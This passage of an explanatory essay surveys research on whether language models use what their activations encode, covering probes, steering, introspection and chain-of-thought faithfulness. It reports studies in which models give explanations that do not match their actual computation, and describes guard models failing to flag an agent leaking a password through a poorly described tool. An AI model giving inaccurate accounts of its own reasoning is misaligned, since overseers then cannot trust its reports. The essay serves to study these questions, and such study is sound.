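| Property damage | 60.4 | 1.9 | 49.1 |
| Fire | 99.5 | 71.2 | 43.7 |
| Unsanitary conditions | 82.4 | 24.3 | 8.1 |
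| Falls and trips | 16.0 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| Spoilage | 9.5 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Average | 57.2 | 19.7 | 32.5 |

The model could recognise most appliance-misuse hazards and choose the right correction once someone had named the hazard, but it almost never corrected them unprompted. This resembles the ford case in which the model knows the relevant fact but considers only the length of the roads. The results for fire are harder to explain, because the model corrected fewer fire hazards with the judge's findings than without them. Stating the danger immediately before the model acts therefore does not reliably help.

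The recognition scores may be somewhat too high, because nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had added none. Some correct answers may therefore have come from a tendency to report hazards, although a correct answer did have to name the right one. The scoring may also understate how well the acting model avoids hazards, because it accepted only one correction for each hazard. The models are older than those in SayDo, so the percentages are probably of little use for judging current ones. Still, recognizing hazards and avoiding them are clearly different abilities, so a test of one is a poor substitute for a test of the other.

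### What a failure to avoid the ford shows

A model that chooses the ford may still know about fords. How strongly its choice suggests that it lacks this knowledge depends on which claim is in question.

In the earlier invented figures, a model that uses its knowledge takes the ford with probability 0.05, and one with a position habit takes it with probability 0.5. If the two explanations start out equally likely, picking the ford is strong evidence that the model didn't use its knowledge, because the odds that it did fall to 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 to 1, a probability of about 0.09.

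Now suppose a model with the knowledge uses it only a quarter of the time and otherwise picks by position. It takes the ford with probability 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.39. A model without the knowledge but with the same position habit takes it with probability 0.5. If the experimenter initially gives a probability of 0.50 that the model has the knowledge, one choice of the ford lowers that only to about 0.44. To learn more, the experimenter would have to ask the model about fords directly or look for a representation of the danger in its activations.

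### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from a model's activations. To build one for the ford, an experimenter with access to those activations would:

1. Write a large number of messages about roads, some with a flooded crossing and some with a passable one, and label each message.
2. Give each message to the model and save its activations at one layer and one token, such as the last token before the answer. In OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, this is a list of 2,880 numbers.
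3. Set some of the messages aside and train the probe on the rest. The model's own weights don't change.
4. Test the probe on the messages that it has not seen, and compare its accuracy with that of a simple method, such as looking for the word "rain".
5. Repeat this at other layers, because a fact may be easier to read at some than at others.

The simplest common probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

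P(flooded) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible.

If the probe does well on new messages, the activations contain enough information to tell a flooded crossing from a passable one. But the model may not have drawn that conclusion itself. Suppose one activation is 1 when the message mentions heavy rain, another is 1 when the road has a ford, and both are otherwise 0. A linear probe can give each a weight of 1 and report a flood whenever the sum is above 1.5. It will be right whenever rain and a ford occur together, even if the model never combined the two facts. A probe with more layers can do more of the reasoning itself. Testing the probe on the message about water released from a reservoir would help show whether the model drew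 the conclusion, because that message mentions neither rain nor a ford.

Even a conclusion the model did draw may not affect its answer. Activations carry a lot of information that is irrelevant to the choice being made. For example, a probe could probably detect whether the driver wrote in British or American English, but that wouldn't show that the spelling affected the model's choice of route.

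Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found a large gap between what they could decode from the models and what the models did. In one task, the model had to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid while seeing only the four neighbouring cells. They trained a linear probe to predict how good each possible move was, measured by the remaining distance to the goal on the part of the map seen so far. With GPT-OSS-20B, the probe identified the best move in 99.7% of positions, but the model chose it in only 62.3%. Across the three models, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34% to 58% of positions, while the reverse happened in less than 2%. The probe also ranked the moves correctly when a wall forced a detour, so it was not merely measuring straight-line distance.

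This is good evidence that the activations contained the information the models needed to choose better, but weaker evidence that the models had already worked out the best move. Unlike the models, the probe learned from the correct answers for 1,200 maps, so its training may explain some of the gap.

### A danger that the output misses

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, found a similar gap with a danger instead of a move. They studied three guard models, which are language models trained to read an exchange and label it safe or unsafe. The exchanges were 180 matched pairs of recordings of AI agents using software tools. The recordings in each pair have the same messages and the same final action, and differ only in the description of the tool that action uses. In one pair, the agent sends a user's name and password to a login tool. In the safe version, the tool's description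 names and explains both fields. In the unsafe version, the fields are labeled "u" and "p" and have no descriptions, so nothing indicates which is for the password.

For each recording, Jiao and Anderson subtracted the guard's score for "safe" from its score for "unsafe". They then counted how often the unsafe recording in a pair had the higher result. Guessing would give 50%, and none of the three guards did better than that.

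They also looked inside the guards. At each layer they took the average difference between the activations for the unsafe and safe recordings:

v = average of (h_unsafe − h_safe), scaled to length 1

The product v·h then measures how far a recording's activations lie in the unsafe direction. Jiao and Anderson always computed v from some pairs and tested it on others. At the best layers, v·h ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly in the guards and up to 98% in general-purpose models.

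To test whether v only detects that some tool has a poor description, the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never used. In the general-purpose model Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 98% to 54%, which is close to guessing, so v depends on whether the edited tool is the one in use. It could still represent "the tool in use has a poor description" without representing harm. The edited descriptions also cover only two of the twelve types of attack in the source collection. The researchers did not rerun the agents or observe any leaked passwords, so "unsafe" means only that the description creates a risk.

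The comparison also favours the internal measure, since it had labelled pairs of exactly this kind to learn from and the guards' output scores did not. A further experiment shows how much this can matter. On the full source collection, with all twelve types of attack, a linear probe on Qwen3-4B scored 77.5 out of 100 when its training data included examples from that collection. When it learned only from five other collections of agent recordings, it scored 41.7. (The score combines precision and recall, averaged over safe and unsafe recordings.)

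The guards judged what another system had done and didn't choose a route or action themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a model's output can fail to reflect a distinction that its activations contain, but not whether this would also happen when a model has to act on a danger. Jiao and Anderson also found little alignment between v and the direction that drives the guards' output. They describe this as a geometric result, not a causal explanation.

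### A map inside a navigating model

Researchers need a task in which the model moves to connect its activations with its route. Arghal, Chen and colleagues used one in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, where GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal on a grid, one move at a time. It saw the whole grid as text, with one token for each cell. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from open floors to mazes. The model chose the best move less often on larger grids and those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so a simple preference for one direction is unlikely to explain its moves.

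The researchers then trained probes on activations from just before the model began to reason. From these activations and a cell's coordinates, a probe predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. The researchers combined the predictions for every cell into a map of the grid. A linear probe identified about 39% of cells correctly, and a small neural network about 70%. The neural network may have computed part of the map itself, or the model may store the map in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

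The decoded map was coarse. The probe usually found the agent and the goal, but often marked several neighbouring cells as well. It was less reliable on walls, which limits what the map can show about hazards, since walls are what the agent has to go around.

To see whether the model's moves fitted this map, Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on each decoded map and on the real grid.

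| Grid size | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Wrong moves that the decoded map would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The moves broadly fit the decoded map, but they fit the real grid slightly better at every size. The last column covers the cases in which the model went wrong. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of these errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. They may be right, but some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by luck, because there are only four directions and often more than one of them is good.

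The map decoded from the model's activations was 75% accurate before the model reasoned about its move and 60% accurate afterward. A separate probe, which tried to predict the model's next ten moves, got the first one right 40% of the time before the reasoning and 54% after it, but its accuracy on the first four moves together fell from 13% to 9%. (Guessing would give 25% for one move and 0.4% for four.) By the end of the reasoning, the activations seem to contain more information about the next step and less about the surroundings. If something similar happens with the ford, a probe that looks only at the end of the reasoning could miss a danger that was easy to decode earlier.

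A further experiment tested whether irrelevant objects affected the route. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, and the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves in this version were suboptimal, but 75% of those went towards the key. On another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it, but a difference that small could easily be chance with about 100 runs of each.

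Arghal and colleagues decoded the model's activations but did not change them, and they leave the causal question to future work. The model's moves could agree with the decoded map just because both depend on the same grid in the input. So the study supports the claim that the model has a rough representation of its surroundings, but it doesn't show that the model uses this representation to choose its route.

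### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses what a probe can decode, researchers change the activations and see whether the choice changes. In the ford example, the experimenter could start with the dry-week message, for which the model usually recommends the short road. While the model is processing the message, the experimenter adds a direction d that stands for a flooded crossing:

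new h = h + α·d

The number α sets the strength of the change. The later layers then work with the altered activations, although the message still describes a dry week. If the model now recommends the long road, and if subtracting d when the message describes a wet morning makes it recommend the ford, then whatever d represents affects the choice. The experimenter also has to try random directions at the same strength, because any large enough change can disrupt a model's answer.

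The best-known experiments of this sort used the Othello model. Luo and colleagues credit Nanda and colleagues (2023) with showing that a linear probe could read the positions of the disks from the model's activations, and that altering the represented positions changed which moves the model predicted. This model therefore used the information the probe had found. It is less clear how far the result extends to models trained on general text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it is contested whether those models have an internal model of the world.

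Luo and colleagues applied the test to the value of moves. They first changed the activations along the direction that their probe used to read those values. This had limited and inconsistent effects on what the models chose. They then learned a different change from pairs of messages that were identical except that one cell was blocked in one and free in the other. From these pairs they fitted a matrix B that predicts how the activations change when the values of the moves change:

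Δh ≈ B·Δv

Here Δv is the change in the values and Δh is the change in the activations. Adding B·Δv shifted the models' choices more consistently, particularly in the later layers. Luo and colleagues also used this kind of edit in a simulated web shop, using a probe to identify which product the model should prefer. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's average score rose from 0.358 to 0.452 on a scale from 0 to 1.

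The best direction for reading a fact is therefore not always one that the model responds to. If adding the probe's "flooded" direction left the answer about the ford unchanged, the model might still use information about the danger in a form that the probe didn't capture. A successful change can be ambiguous too. Blocking a cell alters more than the value of a move, so B may carry information both that the cell is blocked and that moving there is a bad idea. A change learned from wet and dry versions of the driver's message would have the same problem, because it could carry the word "rain" along with the danger. The experimenter could reduce this risk by learning the change from messages about the reservoir and then testing it on messages about rain.

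## Asking the model for its reason after the choice

After the model answers "the long road", the driver can ask, "Why the long road?" The software then gives the model the original message, the answer and the new question as one text. The model continues that text, probably by writing that the rain may have flooded the ford.

The model does not need to remember choosing the road to give this reason. The rain, the ford and the answer are all in the conversation, and the general fact about fords is in the weights. Another model could read the same conversation and give the same reason. The experimenter could also change the answer to "the short road" before asking the question. If the model then replied that the short road saves time, it would be giving a reason for a choice it never made.

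### What the model can use from its earlier computation

The model does have more than the words to go on, because its layers can still use the activations of earlier tokens while it writes its explanation. If h_t^k stands for the activations of token t after layer k, then:

h_t^k depends on h_1^(k−1), ..., h_t^(k−1)

So when the model is about to write "flooded", its tenth layer can use the ninth layer's activations for every earlier token, including the last one before the answer, where the model chose "long". The software usually keeps the numbers needed for this in memory. Otherwise, the model recomputes them from the same text, with only small random variations. If those activations represented the ford as flooded, the explanation can use that information.

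Some of the process is harder for the model to report. Anything it works out only in its last few layers is available only in the last few layers when it processes later tokens, which leaves little computation for putting it into words. The output of the final layer, from which the model computes its probabilities, is not available at all when the model processes later tokens. The conversation looks the same whether "long" was sampled with a probability of 0.2 or 0.8, so to report that its answer was a fluke, the model would have to reconstruct the probability from its earlier activations.

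Even when the information is available to the model, the model may not report it. Training on ordinary text teaches a model what people tend to write when asked for a reason, and people who avoid a ford after rain usually mention the water. Later training rewards answers that human judges, or a program used in their place, rate highly, so a plausible reason gets the same reward whether or not it is the real one. Owain Evans, who studies self-knowledge in language models, told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that this reward almost never depends on whether the model can introspect.

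### Comparing the model with an outsider

A model's explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than what a person or another model would infer from the same conversation. For that, the model would need information about itself that an outside observer can't get, which researchers call "privileged access".

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the experimenter writes 100 different messages about a ford after heavy rain, and the model chooses the long road in all of them. Rerunning each message many times with a dry week instead shows that the rain made the difference in 70 of them. In the other 30, the model picks the road mentioned last whatever the weather. An outsider who reads the 100 conversations and always answers "because of the rain" is right 70 times. If the model also gives that answer every time, its 70% accuracy doesn't show self-knowledge, because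 its answers give the experimenter no more information than the outsider's.

Suppose the model gives the rain as its reason in 66 of the 70 cases where that is correct, and in 19 of the other 30 says it would have picked the same road anyway. It is then right 85 times, 15 more than the outsider. Most of the information comes from the 30 cases where the obvious reason is wrong, so an experimenter who tests only cases where the obvious reason is correct will learn very little.

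A model that fails this test may still have given a true explanation. In the 70 cases where the rain made the difference, "because of the rain" is correct even if the model only guessed it, as the driver also could have.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) ran a version of this comparison on the temperature setting. Models wrote sentences at low or high temperatures and then judged which setting had been used. Other models made the same judgment from the same prompt and sentence. According to a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the models were no better at identifying their own temperature than another model's. Temperature is a hard case, though, because the software applies it after the model has computed its probabilities. The only internal sign of a high temperature is that the model gave low probabilities to some of the chosen tokens.

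*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a larger study, compared the self-reports of twelve models with an outside view of how models behave. It concludes in its subtitle that what language models say about themselves "is generic".

People are often bad at explaining themselves too. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson of evidence that people often make up such explanations. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and most often preferred the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as the reason. The psychologists argued that people in such cases rely on common ideas about what influences a choice, which an observer could apply equally well.

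The comparison with people is limited. By the time the interviewer asks, the shopper's brain is no longer in the state it was in during the choice, whereas the model can still read much of what it computed. But the shopper has spent a lifetime reporting thoughts and having other people question those reports, and a model's training contains little of that. A model also learned to explain choices from text that people wrote, so it could make the same mistakes as people for a different reason. An experimenter can also rerun the model on the same message with the roads in the other order, which nobody can do with a shopper who has already chosen.

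### Explanations that don't match the computation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 with the computation that Anthropic researchers traced inside the model. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

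The tracing relies on a simplified version of the model, so the researchers' account is an approximation too. But the mismatch is easy to understand, because the model learned to add by having its weights adjusted until its answers were right, and learned to describe addition from people's descriptions. An outsider who saw only "36 + 59 = 95" would also have wrongly guessed that the model used the school method.

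*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026), a report on a discussion forum, tested this on tasks that the researchers themselves had taught the models. They fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, which means that they trained them further on a limited set of examples. The models had to answer directly, with no written reasoning. There were four tasks:

- Sorting a list of four to eight numbers into increasing order.
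- Looking up two symbols in a table of numbers, subtracting the smaller number from the larger, and finding the result in a table of colours. The instructions never mentioned the subtraction.
- Finding the first move of a chess puzzle.
- Playing Hot Square Capture, an invented game on a 4 × 4 board in which a piece can capture only when it moves from certain "hot" squares, arranged like one colour of a chessboard.

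The lookup task is the best designed for this purpose. Both tables changed with every example, so the model couldn't memorise the answers and almost certainly had to subtract one value from the other. An explanation that omits the subtraction therefore leaves out a step the model needed.

The researchers measured how often each model solved the task. They then asked it to justify its answer and, except in chess, to state the rules in a separate conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the rules, scored both replies. Training improved performance on every task, but in chess and Hot Square Capture the justifications and stated rules did not improve to match. Instead, the models invented rules. One stated that a move was valid if the square between the two pieces was hot.

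The models explained their sorting more accurately, though they sometimes claimed to have sorted the numbers alphabetically. But the sorted list was already in the conversation when they had to justify it, so the rule was easy to guess. The researchers had the same problem when they replaced the subtraction in the lookup task with addition. The models often stated the rule correctly after training, but they had guessed it about as often before training, so their correct answers were not evidence of self-knowledge.

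These failures support only limited conclusions. The judge compared explanations with the rules of the game, but a model might play well using a shortcut, and an accurate description of that shortcut would score badly. Long training on chess also damaged the models' ability to discuss chess coherently. The models learned the tasks so narrowly that those trained to sort often struggled to insert one new number into a sorted list.

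One reader of the report also thought the two models were too small and suspected that reasoning models would do much better, but withdrew part of this objection after learning from a reply that GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model. Another expected different results from larger, newer models and from tasks the researchers had not directly trained them on. A third suggested that a model can describe a rule it learned as a trait of the character it plays in conversation, but not one it learned only as a habit of prediction. Nobody expects a helpful assistant to know the rules of an invented table game, so the training might produce only the habit.

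The ford case is closer to sorting than to Hot Square Capture. The model learned about floods from ordinary text and can describe them easily, so it will almost certainly give a sensible reason. That makes its explanation more likely to be right, but also easier for an outsider to guess.

Asking what would have changed the answer demands more of the model. Harry Mayne, describing his own paper, reports that models are poor at this. When he and his co-authors asked models to alter an input so that their own answer would change, the models often altered far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they usually altered too little, and the answer stayed the same. The models' written reasoning showed no attempt to predict how they would respond to the altered input, and prompting them to try made almost no difference. In the ford example, a model might claim that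 it would have taken the short road after "slightly less rain", when only a completely dry week changes its answer.

### Models that describe their habits correctly

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that models can describe some of their habits without having been told about them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to always choose the riskier option in multiple-choice questions, such as whether to take a guaranteed $50 or a 50% chance of $100. The training examples did not include words such as "risk". They trained a second copy to always choose the safer option.

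The researchers then asked each model to describe its attitude to risk in a single word, with no examples of its choices in the conversation and no written reasoning. The first model answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. The second answered "cautious" every time. GPT-4o without this training gave a mix of answers, most often "balanced" and "cautious". Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. The question did not reveal which model had which habit, so the models had information about themselves that was not in the conversation.

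However, the first model also tended to describe other people as risk-seeking, including the user's "friend Lucy", though less strongly than itself. Some of the effect may therefore have come from a general association with risk. When Betley and colleagues added examples in which a few other people made ordinary choices, the model almost completely stopped describing others as risk-seeking, even people who were not in those examples, but still described itself that way.

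This kind of self-description could help with the earlier problem that a model might repeatedly avoid the ford because it knows about the hazard or because it is cautious in general. If a model describes itself as very cautious, the experimenter has some reason to suspect general caution. But the description is about how the model usually chooses, so it doesn't establish whether caution or the flooded ford produced this particular answer, and a cautious model may also know about the hazard.

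Another experiment comes closer to the reasons behind a choice. Singh and colleagues describe work by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision. The models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the reports could not have come from common sense. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may have come from information stored during training, and not from the models observing their own decisions. Someone relying on the reports would still care most about their accuracy.

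### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

An explanation usually implies a prediction. If the rain was the reason for the model's choice, the model should predict that it would choose differently in a dry week. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have an advantage in predicting their own behavior.

Researchers gave a model prompts with no single right answer, such as continuing the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and recorded its replies. They then fine-tuned the same model to answer questions about those replies, such as what the second character of its reply would be, without writing out any reasoning. They fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first. Both models then had to predict the first model's behaviour on kinds of task that neither had seen in this training. The two models had to behave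 differently on these tasks, because otherwise the second could succeed by predicting its own behaviour.

Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama 70B's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama 70B predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama 70B stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. GPT-3.5 predicted itself less than one percentage point more accurately than other models predicted it.

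In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no new questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, so it had not simply memorised facts about its old behaviour.

This is some of the best evidence that a model can know things about itself that an outsider does not. But before this training, the models did little better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Evans, who co-wrote the paper, thinks the training may teach a model that a question about "you" is about its own behaviour, not language models in general. The driver's model has probably never had such training. Binder and colleagues also found that models struggled to predict details of longer outputs,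 such as the main character's name in a story they would write.

In the first version of the paper, from 2024, the advantage disappeared when models had to predict whether a user's stated opinion would change their answer. A model predicted this about itself no better than another model did. This question matters more here because it is close to asking what caused a choice.

Critics also question what the advantage means where it exists. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that it could come from differences in the two models' training data or in what they learn easily. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which models predicted other models better the more similar they were. The researchers found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity explains. On this view, an almost identical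 copy of the driver's model would predict the original as well as the original predicts itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model runs the imagined prompt through the same layers that would normally answer it and then reports a property of the result. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access but not as introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent something about its own representations. The distinction may matter less to the driver than to a psychologist, because a model that could reliably simulate its response to a dry week could correctly report whether the rain made a difference, even if it had no insight into how.

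Singh and colleagues reexamined other apparent successes. In one, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels at least as well, so the task didn't require the models to know anything about their activations. In another, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had altered their activations. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open-weight models and added cases in which an unusual prompt, rather than a change to the activations, pushed the model towards a concept. The models often mistook these prompts for direct interference, so they may have noticed that something was odd without knowing what. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude model from the original experiment.

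### Training models to explain themselves

If models give poor explanations because nobody trains them to give accurate ones, researchers can try training them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a model to find out what affected its output, then fine-tuned models to predict the results.

In one task, the researchers took the activations from a sentence such as "Rome is the capital of", substituted them into "Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether the output changed and, if so, what it became. In the other, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and compared the answers with and without it. This second task resembles removing the rain from the driver's message. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model correctly predicted the whole result for Qwen3-8B.

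| What the researchers changed | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Hint in the question | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the researchers had chosen them so that the answer changed in about half. Training greatly improved its predictions, and it did much better than Llama-3.1-8B after the same training. However, the researchers tested the predictions against the original Qwen3-8B, so the trained model was predicting how it would have behaved before training.

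Another of their results supports the critics who attribute the advantage to similarity. The models had to describe what kinds of text activate particular directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. The older, closely related Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, scoring 77.0 out of 100 compared with 76.2. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a more varied test and found that models had no advantage in judging themselves. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama-3.1-8B adapted to follow instructions, to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their behaviour. One set of prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and a second set came from a different source. Both models improved substantially on unseen cases. But when each model received the same training about the other, it judged claims about the other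 model just as well as that model judged claims about itself.

The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ. A hint at the end of a multiple-choice question affects a single token, which a model can perhaps simulate in one pass, while an ordinary conversation gives it much more to simulate. The choice between two roads is more like the multiple-choice question. An experimenter could train a model on thousands of route messages with and without the rain, give another model the same training, and compare their explanations on new messages. If the two did equally well, the training would still have made the explanations more accurate, but the driver could get an equally accurate explanation from the other model.

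## Asking the model to reason before it chooses

When the driver asks for reasoning before the answer, the model's own sentences about rain and streams are part of its input when it chooses a road. If it has written that the ford is probably too deep, that statement helps set the probabilities of "long" and "short", which an explanation written after the answer can't do.

Writing down a step also makes it easier for the model to use. Once the model has written "flooded", the word re-enters at the first layer, so all the layers can build on it, not only the last few. On hard problems, this may be the only way the model can reach the answer.

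The written reasoning can therefore affect the choice, but it doesn't have to. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes read a model's decision about using a software tool from its activations before the model had written any reasoning.

### The silent run and the reasoned run

Let x be the driver's message with an instruction to name only the road, and let a be an answer, such as "the long road". The probability that the model answers x with a, without writing any reasoning first, is p(a | x).

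Let x′ be the same message with a request for reasoning instead, and let c be one complete chain of thought. The model writes c with probability p(c | x′) and then gives the answer a with probability p(a | x′, c), which depends on both the message and the chain. The overall probability of the answer is the sum over every chain the model could write:

p(a | x′) = Σ_c p(c | x′) · p(a | x′, c)

Suppose the possible chains fall into three groups, with these invented probabilities.

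| What the chain is mainly about | Probability of such a chain | Probability of "long" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.686 |
| Travel time | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 |

The products add up to about 0.83, so the model recommends the long road in roughly five runs out of six. The real sum includes far too many chains to calculate. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023), which treats chain-of-thought methods as a sum of this kind, identifies its size as the main technical difficulty. Over repeated runs, the share that end in "long" estimates the sum, because each run draws its own chain and then an answer, as *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes.

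The formula does not require p(a | x′) to equal p(a | x), and *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) explicitly separates the two. Asking the model to reason leaves its weights unchanged but changes the process the experimenter wanted to study. A chain of thought is evidence about the run that contains it, but only indirect evidence about a silent choice the model made earlier. If the chain mentions flooding, the model has the fact and can apply it to these two roads, which makes it more likely that the fact also influenced the silent choice.

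Checking that the two runs agree doesn't close this gap. The model's silent answers could also favour the long road 83% of the time, but only because the message mentions that road last. The rates would then match even though the rain had no effect on the silent answers.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared reasoning models' decisions to refuse or comply with requests with thinking on and off. The decision was the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. The paper argues, partly from other experiments, that the thinking largely rationalises a decision the model has already made. That may be right, but the agreement alone doesn't establish it, because two different processes would also agree if most of the prompts were clear-cut.

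*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the order matters. It studies vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and output movements, such as a vehicle's path. The researchers trained one driving model on an even mix of examples with the reasoning first and with the decision first, so that the same weights could produce either order. On a test of directional commands, the model scored 71.7 out of 100 when it reasoned first and 74.0 when it decided first.

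They also replaced the camera image with a black frame to see how much the decision depended on it. On average, the real image made the correct decision about 1.3 times as probable when the reasoning came first, and about 6.4 times as probable when the decision came first. Some of the image's influence may have passed through the written reasoning, which would make the first figure too low. Still, the two orders had similar scores, but the decision's measured dependence on the image was very different.

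### Three wordings of the request

The experimenter could send the driver's message with any of three instructions:

- Name the road and write nothing else.
- Reason about the choice, then name the road.
- List the risks of each road, then name the road.

The first shows the choice and nothing more.

With the second, the model might write that the short road is quicker but crosses a ford, and that heavy rain has probably raised the stream. It might add that nobody has mentioned a depth gauge, so it will assume the ford is impassable, and that a longer drive is better than getting stuck. The experimenter can see which facts the model took from the message, what assumption it added, and how it weighed a delay against the danger. GPT-5 made this kind of assumption when it said it was treating unknown map cells as impassable. The experimenter can test each part separately, for example by adding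 that the water is only five centimetres deep.

The chain in this reply also shows that the model rejects the short road only after assuming that the ford is impassable. If the chain had begun with "The long road is the better choice" and then given reasons, it would be much more like an after-the-fact explanation, even though all of it came before the final answer.

The third instruction will probably produce the longest list of hazards, including some that make no difference to the choice. The model might mention standing water on the long road and then recommend that road anyway, without explaining how it weighed the two risks. More importantly, the instruction suggests that there are hazards to look for. A model that replies "the ford may have flooded" has shown that it can find the danger when told to look, but the driver's question contained no such hint. The hint may also change the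 choice, so the model could avoid the hazard more often with this prompt than with the driver's question alone.

The experimenter can check this by sending the third prompt with a bridge and a dry week instead of a ford and rain. Suppose the model lists flooding in 19 of 20 runs with the ford and rain, and in 12 of 20 with the bridge and dry week. Flooding is only about 1.6 times as likely to appear when there is a real reason to mention it, so the experimenter can learn little from seeing it in any one list.

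The second instruction isn't neutral either, because asking for reasons may favour considerations that are easy to put into words. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that even starting a model's reasoning with a word such as "Let" or "To" could drastically change its structure, length and accuracy on the same question. Experimenters should therefore try several wordings and publish the exact text of each.

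### What reasoning prompts do to route planning

In experiments on text maps, asking a model to reason before it chooses a route has often improved the route by a large margin. This would not happen if the reasoning only put into words a plan that the model would have followed anyway.

An early example is PPNL (Path Planning from Natural Language), a benchmark that Aghzal, Plaku and Yao (2023) introduced in *Can Large Language Models Be Good Path Planners?* They gave GPT-4 a written description of a 6 × 6 grid with one to five obstacles and asked for a list of moves. GPT-4 reached the goal in 50% to 54% of tasks when the prompt contained solved examples without reasoning, and in 79% when the examples included reasoning. The share of routes that stayed on the grid and avoided obstacles rose from 66% at best to 81%.

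However, the reasoning in those examples covered where the goal was, where the obstacles were and how to avoid them. Like the instruction to list each road's risks, it pointed the model towards the hazards, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of reasoning from the benefit of the reminder. Another prompt, which had GPT-4 track its position after each move without discussing strategy, raised success to 76%. The three-percentage-point difference between this prompt and the reasoning prompt could be chance, since Aghzal and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only about 336 tasks.

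GPT-4 did best, at 96%, when a program warned it that it was one step from an obstacle and let it revise its plan up to three times. The prompt had given the obstacles' locations from the start. Some goals were unreachable, and GPT-4 never recognised this with any prompt, although two of the seven examples in the reasoning prompt showed an unreachable goal.

*GridRoute* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, on larger maps, from 10 × 10 to 30 × 30 cells. Its reasoning prompt told the model to check that the start and end were not blocked, identify the valid moves and build the path step by step. This prompt produced the fewest errors overall. Prompts that told the model to imitate a standard route-finding algorithm gave comparable results, but some failed more often with small models. A prompt with two solved examples and no reasoning did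 about as well as the best algorithm prompts, so examples without written steps can also help.

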